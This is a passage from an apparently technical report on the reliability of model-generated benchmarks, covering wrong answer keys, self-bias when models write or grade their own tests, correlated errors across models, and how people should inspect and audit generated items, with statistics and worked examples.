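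Their figures also show that the harder questions were more often valid. Of the candidates that stumped the weaker model, 39% passed the audit, compared with 32% of all candidates. This was apparently because the most common faults were shortcuts and hints that made questions easier, while wrong keys were rare, at 1.2% of the first drafts. Selecting for difficulty removes questions with shortcuts or hints but concentrates those with wrong keys, so its overall effect depends on which fault the generator makes more often.

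The choice of starting question also involves a trade-off. When none of three models had failed the starting question, 58.1% of the new candidates met all eleven criteria, but the weaker model failed only 12.8%. When all three had failed it, 28.0% met all the criteria and the weaker model failed 39.8%. Difficult starting questions still produced usable questions more often, with 14.2% of first drafts passing both tests, compared with 7.7% for easy ones. These comparisons use only 12 easy and 24 difficult starting questions.

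People then reviewed 301 of the 623 candidates and found defects in 49, or 16%. The most common complaint was awkward Korean. Kim and colleagues had the model revise these 49 using the reviewers' comments. Reviewers accepted 35 of the revised questions, which brought the final test to 287. The revision had introduced a new fault in 8 of the 14 they discarded.

An error in the original question's answer key could survive all of these steps. KLEAR mostly starts from questions that at least two of three Korean models had answered incorrectly, the same kind of selection that HLE used. If the original key is wrong, the list of facts and rules may be wrong too, because GPT-5.5 writes it partly from an explanation written to justify that key. The human reviewers check whether the new answer follows from the list, not whether the list is true. The GPT-5.5 audit might catch the mistake, but the same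 model wrote the list.

### Using a weak solver and a strong one

A developer can combine the two filters by keeping only the items where a strong solver's answer matches the key and a weak solver's does not. Suppose that, in the same pool of 1,000, the weak solver answers 80% of the sound items correctly, and the strong solver answers 95% correctly, including all those the weak one got right. About 142 sound items then pass both filters. If the weak solver matches none of the wrong keys and the strong one matches half, 25 defective items also pass, so 15% of the kept items are defective. If the strong solver matches only a fifth of the wrong keys, that share falls to 7%.

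The defect rate therefore depends mainly on how often the strong solver makes the same mistakes as the generator. The method also limits difficulty, because it discards every question the strong solver can't answer. That matters little in a test for small models, but HLE was meant to challenge the best models available, and there was no stronger solver to check its answer keys. People have to work through each question in such a test, unless a program can verify the answer, as SymPy did for the integrals in Lai and colleagues' study.

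## Can a model be tested fairly on questions it wrote?

Suppose the ferry crew question keeps its wrong answer key of 112, and the model that wrote it later takes the test. The model may well repeat its mistake and get the point, while a better solver gives the correct answer, 74, and gets no point.

The size of the gain depends on how many keys are wrong and how often the generator repeats its mistakes:

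advantage = *K* × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

Here *K* is the share of items with wrong keys, *s*₁ is the share of those keys that the generator repeats when it takes the test, and *s*₂ is the share that another model matches. If 10% of the keys are wrong, and the generator repeats 70% of them while an equally good model matches 20%, the generator scores 5 points higher, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

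A round-trip check, which keeps only the questions where the solver's answer matches the key, doesn't make the test fair if the generator is also the solver. It leaves fewer wrong keys, but the generator has given the same wrong answers as those that remain, so it gets credit for them when it repeats them on the test.

### Measuring self-bias

A model may score well on its own test merely because the test is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for this by comparing the model with a group of reference models:

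relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

For example, a model might score 84% on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on a human-written test, where they average 60%. Its relative scores are 1.20 (84/70) and 1.10 (66/60), so its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests with BenchMaker, which Yuan had also helped develop. Each model then took all the tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 7 and 4 percentage points if the reference models average 70%.

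The results for individual models are less reliable. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven had been trained on the human-written mathematics problems and four on the language questions. Such training raises a model's score on the human test, which makes its self-bias look too small and that of the other models look too large.

The averages don't have this problem. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores average 1 on any test, and the human test doesn't affect the average self-bias. An average self-bias of 0.103 means that a model typically scored about 10% above the group's average on its own test.

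### Wrong keys, topics and style

A generator may also write questions on topics where it is more accurate, or word them in a way that it is more likely to interpret correctly. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect by changing one part of a test at a time.

| Source of self-bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions with the model's own keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
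| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human-written questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The effects must overlap, because their sum is larger than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics).

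The definition of the topic effect requires people to reword and answer the questions, but Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini because human work would have cost too much. If o3-mini shares some of the tested model's mistakes, part of the measured topic effect is really due to wrong keys. The wrong-key effect could also be too large, because it was estimated from keys that the models gave to questions written by people, and a generator probably makes fewer mistakes on questions it has written and checked itself.

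Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own keys at least as often, on average, as with keys from a model picked at random. If *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the chance that model *i* gives answer *y*, the difference in agreement is

½ × the average over all pairs *i*, *j* of Σ*ᵧ* [*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*)]²

which can't be negative, because squares can't be. Suppose one model answers the crew question with 74 nine times in ten and with 112 otherwise, and a second model does the reverse. Each agrees with its own key 82% of the time and with the other's 18% of the time.

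The difference is zero if all the models give the same answers equally often, even if the answers are wrong. A test can therefore have no self-bias and still have many wrong keys.

If wrong keys are the main cause, self-bias should mostly disappear when a program sets the keys. *SemVerBench* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It tests whether models understand the rules for which versions of a software package are compatible, and two independent programs work out the answers. No model did significantly better on items from its own family, and Gemini did worse on its own items (70.0%) than on those from other models (83.9%). But each family wrote only 60 items, and GPT-4.1's 10-point advantage on its own items could be due to chance.

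### When the same model also grades

Tasks such as translation have no single correct answer, so a model may both write the test and grade the responses. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then converted the grades into ranks, where 1 is best. The table shows average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

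| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude also came last on both of the others.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means the model favors itself. For Claude this is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. To measure the effect of writing alone, the researchers had MetricX-QE, an independent program for scoring translations, do the grading. They measured the effect of grading alone by using texts written by people.

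| Model | Writes only | Grades only | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

All three models had a larger self-bias when they wrote and graded than when they only wrote, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. Only Claude's result clearly fits that conclusion. Gemini and GPT-4.1 had a slightly larger self-bias when they only graded than when they did both, though the texts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

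Writing the test texts can give a model an advantage even without an answer key, because a model that knows a language poorly tends to reuse the same few patterns, which may be easier for it to translate. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. One Aymara text about cell phones repeats one word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a tidy paragraph without the repetition. A reviewer would reject such a text, so ordinary quality control might have removed some of this self-bias.

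Choosing varied texts also helped. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied texts from each model with the 50 least varied. When MetricX-QE did the grading, Gemini's self-bias was −0.17 on the varied texts and −0.24 on the others, and Claude's went from −0.21 to slightly above zero. When the models did their own grading, variety made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

Most of these results come from languages that the models know poorly. The models showed no consistent self-bias when they wrote texts in English for translation into Bemba and Aymara. In translation from Chinese into English, each model still gave itself the highest average grade, but by less than a tenth of a point. The researchers also had models write and grade general chatbot questions. Gemini and Claude had almost no self-bias in English and more in Bemba, while GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both.

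The study also treats the ranking by the other two models as the truth. Suppose Gemini grades fairly, but GPT-4.1 and Claude each place themselves above it. Gemini will then rank better on its own test than on theirs, on average, and will seem to favor itself. Some of each model's measured self-bias may therefore come from the other models' bias toward themselves, and measuring how much would require human rankings of the same translations.

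### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge that picks its own bad answer may prefer its own text, or it may be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which a judge had given a worse answer than a rival, and measured how often it still chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model. A judge that chooses the replacement just as often has no special preference for its own text.

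On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier experiments had reported. The rest may be real favoritism, and for some judges it is large. Gemma 2 9B chose its own, worse answer 43.5% of the time on one set of general instructions, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

A model acting as judge can inflate its own score relative to its rivals' even if it doesn't favor its own text. Its judgments are likely to be least reliable on questions it can't answer. Its own answers to those questions are all wrong, while some of its rivals' answers are right, so its grading errors hide more of its own failures than of theirs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they used a model's answers as the answer key. Each model used this way overrated models weaker than itself, because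 it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own.

Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments ranked them higher than the other judges did, a bias that would not have shown up in a count of how often a judge puts itself first.

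### Changing the judge or leaving out a model's own items

The simplest remedy is to have a different model do the grading. In the translation study, using MetricX-QE as the judge in place of the generator cut self-bias by 83% for Claude and 52% for Gemini, but by only 19% for GPT-4.1. The new judge should also come from a different model family, since earlier research summarized in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges tend to favor related models.

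Developers can also exclude a model from the items it wrote. In *MathDuels*, where models write mathematics problems for one another, Xu and colleagues did this for all 19 models. Each model therefore took a slightly different test, and the authors of the hardest problems had an advantage because they didn't have to solve them. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every problem together, using the Rasch model from educational testing:

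chance of solving a problem = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

A model gets no extra credit for skipping a set of hard problems. One conflict of interest remained, because GPT-5.4 decided the final answer keys and also had the highest rating as a solver. This probably made little difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly always chosen the same answers.

An average can hide large effects on individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest, while MiniMax M3 scored 19 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1 dropped from a clear second place to roughly level with third. These gaps compare raw scores, so they may partly reflect how hard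 each family's tasks were for all models.

A developer who used only one generator can repeat part of the work with another. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, did this by replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7. The bias affected whichever model had written the conversations, and the ranking of the others barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. If this holds for other tests, a developer who uses a single generator can still rank the other models fairly.

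### Combining several generators

Yuan and colleagues tried several remedies and then combined them. The generators shared their lists of topics, and a randomly chosen generator reworded each question. Each generator then received the other models' answers and reasoning, and either kept or changed its answer key. The table shows the results in mathematics. The last column is the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one.

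| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With shared topics | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| With rewording | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| With revised keys | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| With all three | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, with tests pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

The first three remedies did surprisingly little. Rewording helped in mathematics but not in common-sense reasoning, and according to the translation study, a model may add its own patterns to a text it rewrites. Of the revised keys, o3-mini judged 89.2% correct, up only slightly from 87.7%, and Gemini's keys got slightly worse.

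Most of the improvement in fairness came from pooling questions written by different models. When five generators contribute equally, only a fifth of the items can contain a given model's own mistakes, and each of the other generators has the same advantage on its own fifth. These advantages largely cancel when the generators are compared with each other, but the wrong answer keys remain in the test. A model that wrote none of the items has no such advantage, so a pooled test may still be unfair to it.

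Weighted pooling takes more items from some generators than from others. It starts with equal shares and compares how models score on each generator's items with how they score on the whole pool. Generators whose results correlate better with the pool get a larger share, and this repeats until the shares settle. Weighting barely raised the correlation with the human test when there were three generators, from 0.909 to 0.912, but raised it from 0.937 to 0.955 when there were seven. Because the method rewards agreement, a generator that avoids a mistake most of the others make could lose some of its share.

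Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the complete method raised the average correlation with human tests from 0.655 to 0.833 and reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that models process, which is a small increase for that improvement. The correlation is well short of 1, so the resulting test is not a replacement for a good human-written one.

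### How often do different models make the same mistake?

All these remedies work better if different models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, where most questions had ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of shared errors, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

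Wrong keys inflate these figures. If two good models give the right answer and the key is wrong, the comparison counts this as a shared mistake. The problem grows as models improve, because wrong keys then cause a larger share of their apparent errors.

The same problem affects research on newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth as

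*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For these three, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A group of ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

Some of the correlation among the strong models could come from wrong labels. Suppose that 4% of the labels were wrong and that each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of the pairs. All three judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that it made little difference. But they did this with the small models, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly matter.

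In one experiment, choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The errors of strong models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. For pairs of one strong and one small model, the correlation was only 0.07. But adding small models didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. A mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

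How often models make the same errors depends heavily on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

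The results in mathematics are much better. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems and compared ways of choosing among them. When the model scored its own solutions, it chose a correct one for 30.0% of the problems. Choosing its most common answer raised this to 36.7%, and choosing the answer that four models from different companies agreed on raised it to 56.7%. That was the highest possible result, because none of the 12 solutions to the remaining problems was correct. With only 30 problems, the last improvement is six more correct answers, but it strongly supports checking mathematics answer keys against other models' answers.

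Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on two sets of competition problems, but it happened on 3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14% of the MMLU-Pro sample. The chance is roughly

chance that all *M* models are wrong × *s*^*M*

where *s* is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. If all four models are wrong on 20% of the questions and *s* is 0.9, they will give the same wrong answer on 13% of them. If *s* is 0.3, that falls to 0.2%. Wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems can be almost any number, while a multiple-choice question has only a few options. Some of the 14% may also be due to MMLU-Pro's own faults, since a second correct option counts as a wrong answer.

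Developers might be able to find independent models by comparing their writing. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 everyday prompts from 38 models and compressed the answers in pairs. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs of models with the most different patterns had about half as many shared mistakes beyond those expected by chance as the pairs with the most similar patterns. The link was fairly weak, so this method could help a developer choose a second model but can't guarantee that the two will make different mistakes.

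### When the models are far apart

Self-bias matters less when the models differ greatly in quality. An advantage of 0.10 in relative score can't put a model with an unbiased score of 0.80 ahead of one at 1.20, but it can reverse the order of two models at 1.00 and 1.05.

The translation study supports using model-written tests in such cases. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and graded a test in Bemba for three weaker models, and all three tests ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Gemma's average rank was between 1.11 and 1.16 on every test, while Qwen's ranged from 2.29 on Claude's test to 2.56 on GPT-4.1's.

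None of the three generators was among the models compared, so the comparison doesn't measure how much they would have favored themselves. It suggests that a strong model can write a useful test for choosing among much weaker ones, especially in a language that has no human-written test. In a comparison between Gemini and Claude, the winner would have depended on which of the two wrote and graded the test.

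## What should a human inspection look like?

Even if every item in a generated set is defective, the results may still look like a genuine finding. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes such a case. The study aimed to test how well judge models distinguish faithful answers from false ones in Turkish and English. For the Turkish items, DeepSeek read a short Wikipedia passage and wrote one answer that was faithful to it and one that contradicted it. The English items came from HaluEval, an existing benchmark.

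One of the judges, GLM, scored 96% in English but only about 64% in Turkish. Ballı tested this gap in several ways, and each made it more convincing:

- Increasing the sample from 50 items to 500 narrowed the margin of error, and the gap remained.
- Technical reports on GLM suggested an explanation, since its training data was mostly Chinese and English.
- In a controlled experiment, Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, and GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%. This seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's answers in particular.

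The software's five-token limit on replies created a false gap between DeepSeek and Gemini. Five tokens are enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but the limit cut DeepSeek's answers off after about two words. Gemini's answers ran through separate code without this limit.

Ballı discovered this by reading about twenty items. In 81.0% of the set, the false answer was the start of a conversational phrase such as "Of course". In another 12.2%, it was identical to the faithful answer. In the remaining 6.8%, it was another kind of fragment, so no item was valid. With a limit of 300 tokens, 98.8% of the items were valid and GLM scored 100%.

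Ballı concludes that only reading the items could have exposed the fault. That is a little too strong, because a comparison of lengths had already shown that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı took this difference as a reason GLM found the items difficult, and nobody understood what it meant until someone looked at the text.

### Reading a few items first

Some test items can be checked by a program. If one program creates a false answer by changing a number in the true one, a second program can confirm that the two answers differ. Ballı tried this on 50 Turkish sentences, 20 of which the first program had left unchanged by design, and the comparison found all 20. It would also have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's false answers that were copies of the true ones. But it can't show whether a freely written answer is a plausible falsehood or only the beginning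 of a sentence, so a person has to read some of these answers.

Ballı proposes a short routine for every combination of generator, language and prompt, to carry out before calculating any results:

1. Read 15 to 20 items in full.
2. Report the average length of the generated text.
3. Report how many false answers copy the true one, and how many are fragments or begin with conversational filler.
4. If 10% or more are broken in these ways, repair the process or leave those items out.

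The thresholds come from this one case, and Ballı doesn't present them as a general standard. The routine is good at catching widespread defects, but if 5% of the items were defective, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about a third of the time. Ballı did not apply the routine to the English items, on the grounds that HaluEval was an established benchmark.

### Before or after the freeze

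Reading items early lets a developer repair the generator while changes are still easy. An audit after the developer has frozen the set measures the quality of the items test-takers will see. The two inspections need separate samples, because a defect rate measured before the repairs doesn't describe the repaired set.

As in PubHealthBench, defects outside the inspected sample stay in the set. *InsightVQA* (2026), a test of how models interpret emotions in images, reports that inspectors checked 6,400 images and passed 92.5%. The developers deleted the failures, about 480 images, and describe the 138,008 that remain as "pristine". If the sample was typical, about 9,900 of those would also have failed inspection.

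*MisleadQA* froze its question set before the audit and chose the sample before anyone had judged an item. It kept the defective items that the audit found, so the published defect rate describes the version that models were tested on.

### Who inspects

Some questions, such as those in graduate chemistry, need an inspector who knows the subject, while any careful reader can check a ferry fare against a passage. Judging whether a question is well written is also harder than it looks. An earlier study had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts 25% of the time, so Balepur and colleagues instead had a graduate researcher with experience of multiple-choice tests label the questions. A colleague with the same background also labeled a sample of them.

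Inspectors also need practice on examples with known answers. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the researchers chose 16 students from 30 candidates, trained them on 50 examples, and had them check one another's work. A student who made a mistake lost $3, and the one who caught it gained $3. Such a scheme gives inspectors a reason to look for errors, but it may also encourage them to dispute sound items.

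Even trained people miss details. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 labels describing research papers, with help from a language model. People had already checked these labels, but 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from confusing text written by people with text written by models.

Developers who inspect their own items also know what each question was supposed to mean, so they may not notice wording that doesn't convey it. Colleagues who didn't help write the items are better inspectors, and people from outside the project are better still.

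### Answering before seeing the key

An inspector who sees the earlier bicycle question with "Tuesday" marked as correct may well approve it without considering Thursday, but one who has to answer it without the key is more likely to notice that both are correct.

People tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions weren't any faster than the others, but most groups of them felt more confident, and their labels moved toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose. An inspection that starts from a model's answers can therefore add to self-bias.

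The themes were a matter of interpretation, so moving toward the model's labels wasn't necessarily a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers, in which 2,784 people reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and a bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

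Many inspection forms ask for an explanation only when the inspector rejects an item, which makes approval the easier choice. A developer can balance the effort by also asking for a reason to approve, such as the sentence in the source that supports the key.

Neither experiment used test questions, so we don't know how large the effect would be in an audit. Many model-written items also come with a fluent explanation of the key, which may be more persuasive than a bare label or number. The effect is likely to be most harmful when the key is wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research in which labels from a model lowered people's accuracy when the model was mistaken.

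An inspection form for a multiple-choice reading test could have these steps:

1. The inspector sees the passage, the question and the options, and marks every option that the passage supports.
2. The inspector decides whether the question is clear.
3. The form reveals the key, and the inspector records whether it is the only option marked in step 1.
4. The inspector copies out the words in the passage that support the key, or explains what is wrong.

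If solvers won't see the passage, the inspector should first read the question without it, to notice any missing context. If the answer key has to be true as well as supported by the passage, the inspector also needs time and permission to consult other sources.

Answers from other models can help too, if inspectors answer the questions first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people reveal about themselves in short texts, annotators saw a model's labels only after recording their own. The model's labels then helped them find some cases they had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian.

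### How many people, and who settles disputes

Two inspectors will sometimes disagree about an item, and the rule for settling disagreements affects the result. Suppose each inspector catches 70% of the defective items and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

- If one objection from two inspectors is enough to reject an item, they catch 91% of the defective items and lose about 10% of the sound ones.
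- If a majority of three has to object, they catch 78% and lose less than 1%.
- If both of two inspectors have to object, they catch only 49%.

A developer who is cleaning a set and can easily generate more items should reject an item after one objection. *SurGE* (2025), a test of how well models write surveys of scientific research, kept a reference paper only if both annotators called it usable. *InsightVQA* uses a majority of three and publishes how often all three agreed, which shows how many approvals were disputed.

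In an audit that estimates a defect rate, counting every disputed item as defective would overstate the rate. It is better to have a third person examine the disputed items and decide. This won't catch defects that both original inspectors missed, and in practice they will miss many of the same ones. For example, two people who know no chemistry will both approve a plausible but wrong answer to a chemistry question.

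### Why high agreement can mislead

Researchers often report how much their inspectors agreed as evidence that the verdicts are reliable. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people gave the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance with the formula (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *P* is the raw agreement and *E* is how often the two would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "sound". Gwet's AC1, used in the YourBench study, has the same formula but calculates *E* differently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

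The table shows three invented audits of 100 items. Raw agreement is 90% in all of them, and each inspector rejects five of the ten disputed items.

| Both say sound | Both say defective | Disputed | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, the inspectors never agree that an item is defective. They may be rejecting items at random, yet raw agreement and AC1 are high because nearly all verdicts are "sound". The earlier audit of scenarios about AI agents that overstep their authority had this pattern, so its kappa would be slightly below zero.

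An inspector who approves everything can also look accurate. Balepur and colleagues compared automatic judges with expert labels for writing errors in student exam questions. A rule that always answered "not flawed" was right 93% of the time, but its kappa was 0.

Kappa has the opposite problem when defects are rare, because a single verdict can change it completely. In the *MisleadQA* audit, both annotators approved 149 items and disagreed about one, which gives a kappa of 0. If both had rejected that item, kappa would have been 1. The researchers reported raw agreement for this reason. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Who Annotates in NLP?* with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar coefficient that can turn negative for rare categories.

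Raw agreement also depends on the type of question. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), researchers recorded how published papers had used human evaluation. They agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice ones, partly because chance agreement is more likely when there are only two answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was almost the same for both types, at 0.51 and 0.52.

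The counts are the most useful thing to publish, as in the first three columns of the table. But if inspectors find almost no defects, readers can't tell from the counts whether the items are good or the inspectors are careless. Developers can find out by secretly adding items they know are defective, like the mismatched advice scenarios described earlier.

### The *MisleadQA* audit

Each *MisleadQA* question has three short texts that a solver may see. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. One text gives this figure, another correctly states that the wage was $5.15 a year later, and the last falsely gives $5.15 for 1997. The test measures how often the last two lead a model to answer $5.15.

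Six members of the research group, none of whom had helped to build the items, carried out the audit. Each judged 50 items, and two people judged each item independently. They answered three yes-or-no questions, which in this example would be:

- Does the correct text clearly support $4.25 for 1997?
- Does the text about 1998 clearly support $5.15, and does it differ from the question only in the date?
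- Does the false text clearly support $5.15 for 1997, and is it otherwise identical to the correct one?

The one item that failed was a question about Jamie Elliott, but the name in two of its texts was James Harry Elliott. One annotator objected that these might not be the same person, and a third annotator agreed.

These three questions are precise and fit the purpose of the test well, but they don't cover every way an item can be wrong. The annotators had to accept the source facts, so the audit could have missed errors in them. It could also have missed a second correct answer, because none of the questions asks about the item's other wrong options.

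Two language models had looked for second correct answers before the freeze. They flagged 266 of the 1,100 candidates, and a person reviewed those and excluded 64. The audit was therefore the main human check on items in the final set that neither model had flagged.

The annotators also saw the correct answer from the start, and they had to write a note for every "no" but not for a "yes". Both may have made them more likely to approve items. The audit left out a supplement of 25 items, which needed checking more than the rest because the developers had dropped or held back 75 of its 100 candidates, compared with 41 of 1,000 for the main set.

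### The *MIRROR* audit

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether models know the limits of their own abilities. Language models wrote its 5,000 basic questions, and a question stayed if at least two of three other models gave the same answer. One author then labeled 420 items from six experiments by hand, without seeing the automated labels. Hiding those labels is a good protection against deferring to them, and *MisleadQA* lacked it.

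The author's labels matched the automated ones in 89.8% of cases. Wang attributes 40 of the disagreements to software that misread a model's response, one to an ambiguous item and one to a real labeling error. The paper therefore reports a "genuine error rate" of 0.24%, or 1 in 420.

That figure comes from an audit of the automated labels, so it is not the defect rate of the questions. Most of the errors the audit found were in reading the responses, and it gives little evidence of whether the recorded answers are right. According to the documentation released with the data, some of those answers may be wrong, and the developers did not finish checking the answers to 597 longer tasks.

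The misread responses also matter more than one would expect from the 0.24% rate, because 35 of the 40 came from an experiment on whether models notice false premises, which had 220 items in the audit. If the software misreads a response, the model's score can be wrong even though the question is sound. The same author also decided which disagreements were harmless, after the automated labels were no longer hidden. An independent person should have made that decision.

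In a separate exercise, five people labeled 600 items without seeing the automated labels. All five agreed on 85.5% of the items, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.851. This is much better evidence that different people would apply the labels the same way. But the published figures compare the five with one another, not with the automated labels. They also wouldn't show a mistake that all five made, for example because the question misled them or none of them knew the subject.

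*MisleadQA* used independent reviewers, and *MIRROR* hid the automated labels from its reviewers. A developer could easily do both. Neither audit took the more demanding step of having someone with the relevant knowledge solve each sampled question and check the answer against an outside source.

### How often do researchers report their checks?

Many benchmarks have no reported human inspection. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 672 programming benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025. About 46% had no quality check, and 45.8% had a manual one. The number with a manual check rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025, partly because the number of new benchmarks grew rapidly.

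When people do check or label data, papers usually leave out details that readers need to judge the work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the number of items for 86.0% of the tasks and the recruitment method for 90.4%, but they provided the instructions for only 34.1% and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%.

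The papers named no measure of agreement between annotators for 1,103 (58%) of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 onward. Some of these tasks had only one annotator, so there was no agreement to measure. The researchers may also have trained people or written instructions without mentioning it. Papers gave less detail about people rating model output than about people helping to build a dataset.

Neither survey measured what share of a benchmark's items people had inspected. Cao and colleagues count partial checks as manual checks, so their 45.8% includes benchmarks in which people read only a sample. Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed all kinds of annotation, and audits of finished test items are only a small part of that.

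## How many items must people inspect?

Suppose someone inspects 50 random items from a large set and finds no defects. If 2% of the set were defective, this would happen 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If 6% were defective, it would happen less than 5% of the time. The inspection is therefore good evidence that the defect rate is below 6%, but only weak evidence against a rate of 2%.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any sample size. If the defect rate is *p*, the chance of finding no defects in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

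*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

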